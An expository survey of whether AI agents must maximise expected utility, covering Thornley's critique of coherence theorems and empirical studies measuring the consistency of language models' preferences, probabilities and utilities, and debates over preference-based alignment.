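For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety had referred to "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose one course of action when a better one is available. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no such theorems exist. He explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents who satisfy the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that other agents will lose anything. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that they will, but these arguments rely on assumptions that may be false.

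Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent manages a charity's money. It would rather give a museum £1 million than £900,000, but has no preference between a grant to a clinic and either museum grant. This isn't indifference, because if the agent were indifferent between the clinic grant and the £1 million museum grant, it would prefer the clinic grant to the £900,000 one. If it swaps the £1 million museum grant for the clinic grant, and then swaps that for the £900,000 museum grant, it has lost £100,000 without ever choosing something it liked less than what it had.

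The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the £1 million museum grant, it refuses the £900,000 one and keeps the clinic grant. This never requires it to act against its preferences, since it has no preference between the clinic grant and the smaller museum grant.

Critics have answered that an agent following this rule behaves as if its preferences were complete. That is true of any one series of offers. But if the agent had started with the clinic grant, it might have accepted the £900,000 museum grant in exchange. No single utility function fits both choices, because one that justified giving up the £1 million museum grant for the clinic grant would have to value the clinic grant at least as highly, and therefore more highly than the £900,000 museum grant.

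The rule has a drawback, because the agent has to remember what it turned down and let this affect its choices, as Buchak's cautious chooser does. Savage would object to that, but the example shows that the threat of exploitation alone doesn't force an agent to have complete preferences. Researchers have to test trained systems to find out whether they have such gaps in their preferences.

### Measuring utilities in language models

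Much of the testing has been on large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Since a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply, researchers can check its consistency much more thoroughly than a person's. In an early test from 2023, GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent in how it divided budgets between two goods. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the test used relatively few budgets and that richer tests would be harder to pass.

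In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

They then looked for utilities that would predict the choices. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

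P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted choices better for larger models. The probability that a model's preferences among three outcomes were circular also fell with size, to below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model answering at random.

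To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the utility implied by a model's choices for each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and the gap shrank as models grew. This is a more demanding test than checking for circular preferences, because the utilities come partly from how often a model changes its answer, and such a scale might not have worked for gambles. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

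Some of the utilities were disturbing. In GPT-4o's, for example, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models and that developers should learn to control these systems.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) comes closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's own method. It derives each model's utility for money from its choices about contracts, using the model's own estimates of its chance of success. Every model's utility rose with its profit. The models also became less averse to risk when they were losing money, as prospect theory predicts for people.

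### Do the preferences hold up elsewhere?

If a model really prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer it when that outcome improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They kept 100 of these "ladders" and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. For each ladder and comparison, they checked whether the model chose the ladder's outcome at least as often at every step up.

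| Model | Consistent comparisons without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before it answers, improved consistency more than size did, and the largest model was less consistent than the mid-sized one. The standard is strict, because one small dip among seven steps counts as a failure. The judgements of which versions were better also came from another model, although human reviewers checked the ladders. Still, the results show that utilities can fit a fixed list of outcomes well and fail when the list changes slightly.

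Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on all four axioms and also found that those that reasoned complied more often than those that didn't. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, took a gamble almost exactly when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount. But when the prompt told it to feel mild fear, it never gambled. It also strongly preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. This preference doesn't violate Savage's axioms by itself, since the model might have expected the unknown odds to be bad. Ruling that out requires a pair of choices like Ellsberg's.

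Language models' numerical judgements are less consistent. People increasingly use AI agents that ask a language model how much a customer would pay for something, estimate a utility function from the answers and choose on the customer's behalf. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), six models made such judgements about flights, apartments and hotels. Even the best-fitting utility function left large inconsistencies.

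Probabilities can be inconsistent too. If a model gives a share price a 60% chance of rising and a 50% chance of not rising, someone can sell it a bet on each outcome, for 60 cents and 50 cents, that pays $1 if it wins. The model pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit a gambler could make from models' forecasts about share prices. They found substantial incoherence, and adding irrelevant details to the question could make it ten times worse.

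Even consistent preferences may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the 2025 method with seven models, and the resulting utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

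An agent that maximised the expected value of these utilities should try harder for the outcome it prefers, unless effort has a downside or makes no difference. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since work done under an instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also did worse work for plainly harmful causes.

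This is good evidence that the utilities don't work as incentives for writing, but it doesn't show that they never matter. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study in which models' preferences did predict which charities they recommended and which requests they refused. A developer may be pleased that a model writes equally well whatever the prize.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating consistency tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function in the economist's sense. These results seem to support that recommendation, since a model's choices can satisfy the axioms in one kind of test and violate them in another. Researchers therefore need to say which choices they measured.

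Developers could also train models to be more consistent. Andrews proposes adding a penalty for violating the axioms. A computer can calculate this penalty without knowing the right answers. But he stresses that consistency isn't enough for good behaviour, because a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

### Should preferences be the target?

Developers already use people's preferences to train language models. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a program to predict which answer people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

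In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the "preferentist" view, that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible, and with a group if it does the same for the group's combined preferences. They argue that people form preferences from values and reasons, which a ranking of options leaves out. Some values may also be impossible to compare, in which case no utility function can represent them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated.

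*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) applies this criticism to current training methods, which tend to treat people's preferences as if they were all alike and never changed. A rating of two answers records which one a person chose, but not whether she chose it because it was true, because it was polite or because she was in a hurry.

A defender of expected utility can reply that the theorem doesn't depend on where a ranking comes from. A ranking based on the duties of a good assistant can satisfy the axioms, just as one based on a customer's wishes can. Such an assistant would also need some way to weigh risks, for example when a medical answer would help most people who ask but harm a few. This reply works only if the duties rank every pair of options, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt.

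Ajayi and colleagues give a different reason to want consistent values. They argue that we can trust an agent only if its choices in one situation help us predict its choices in another. But their test requires less than maximising expected utility. An agent passes if, whenever it prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers any improved version of the first to the second. The agent with the museum and clinic grants could pass and still have no preference between the museum and the clinic.
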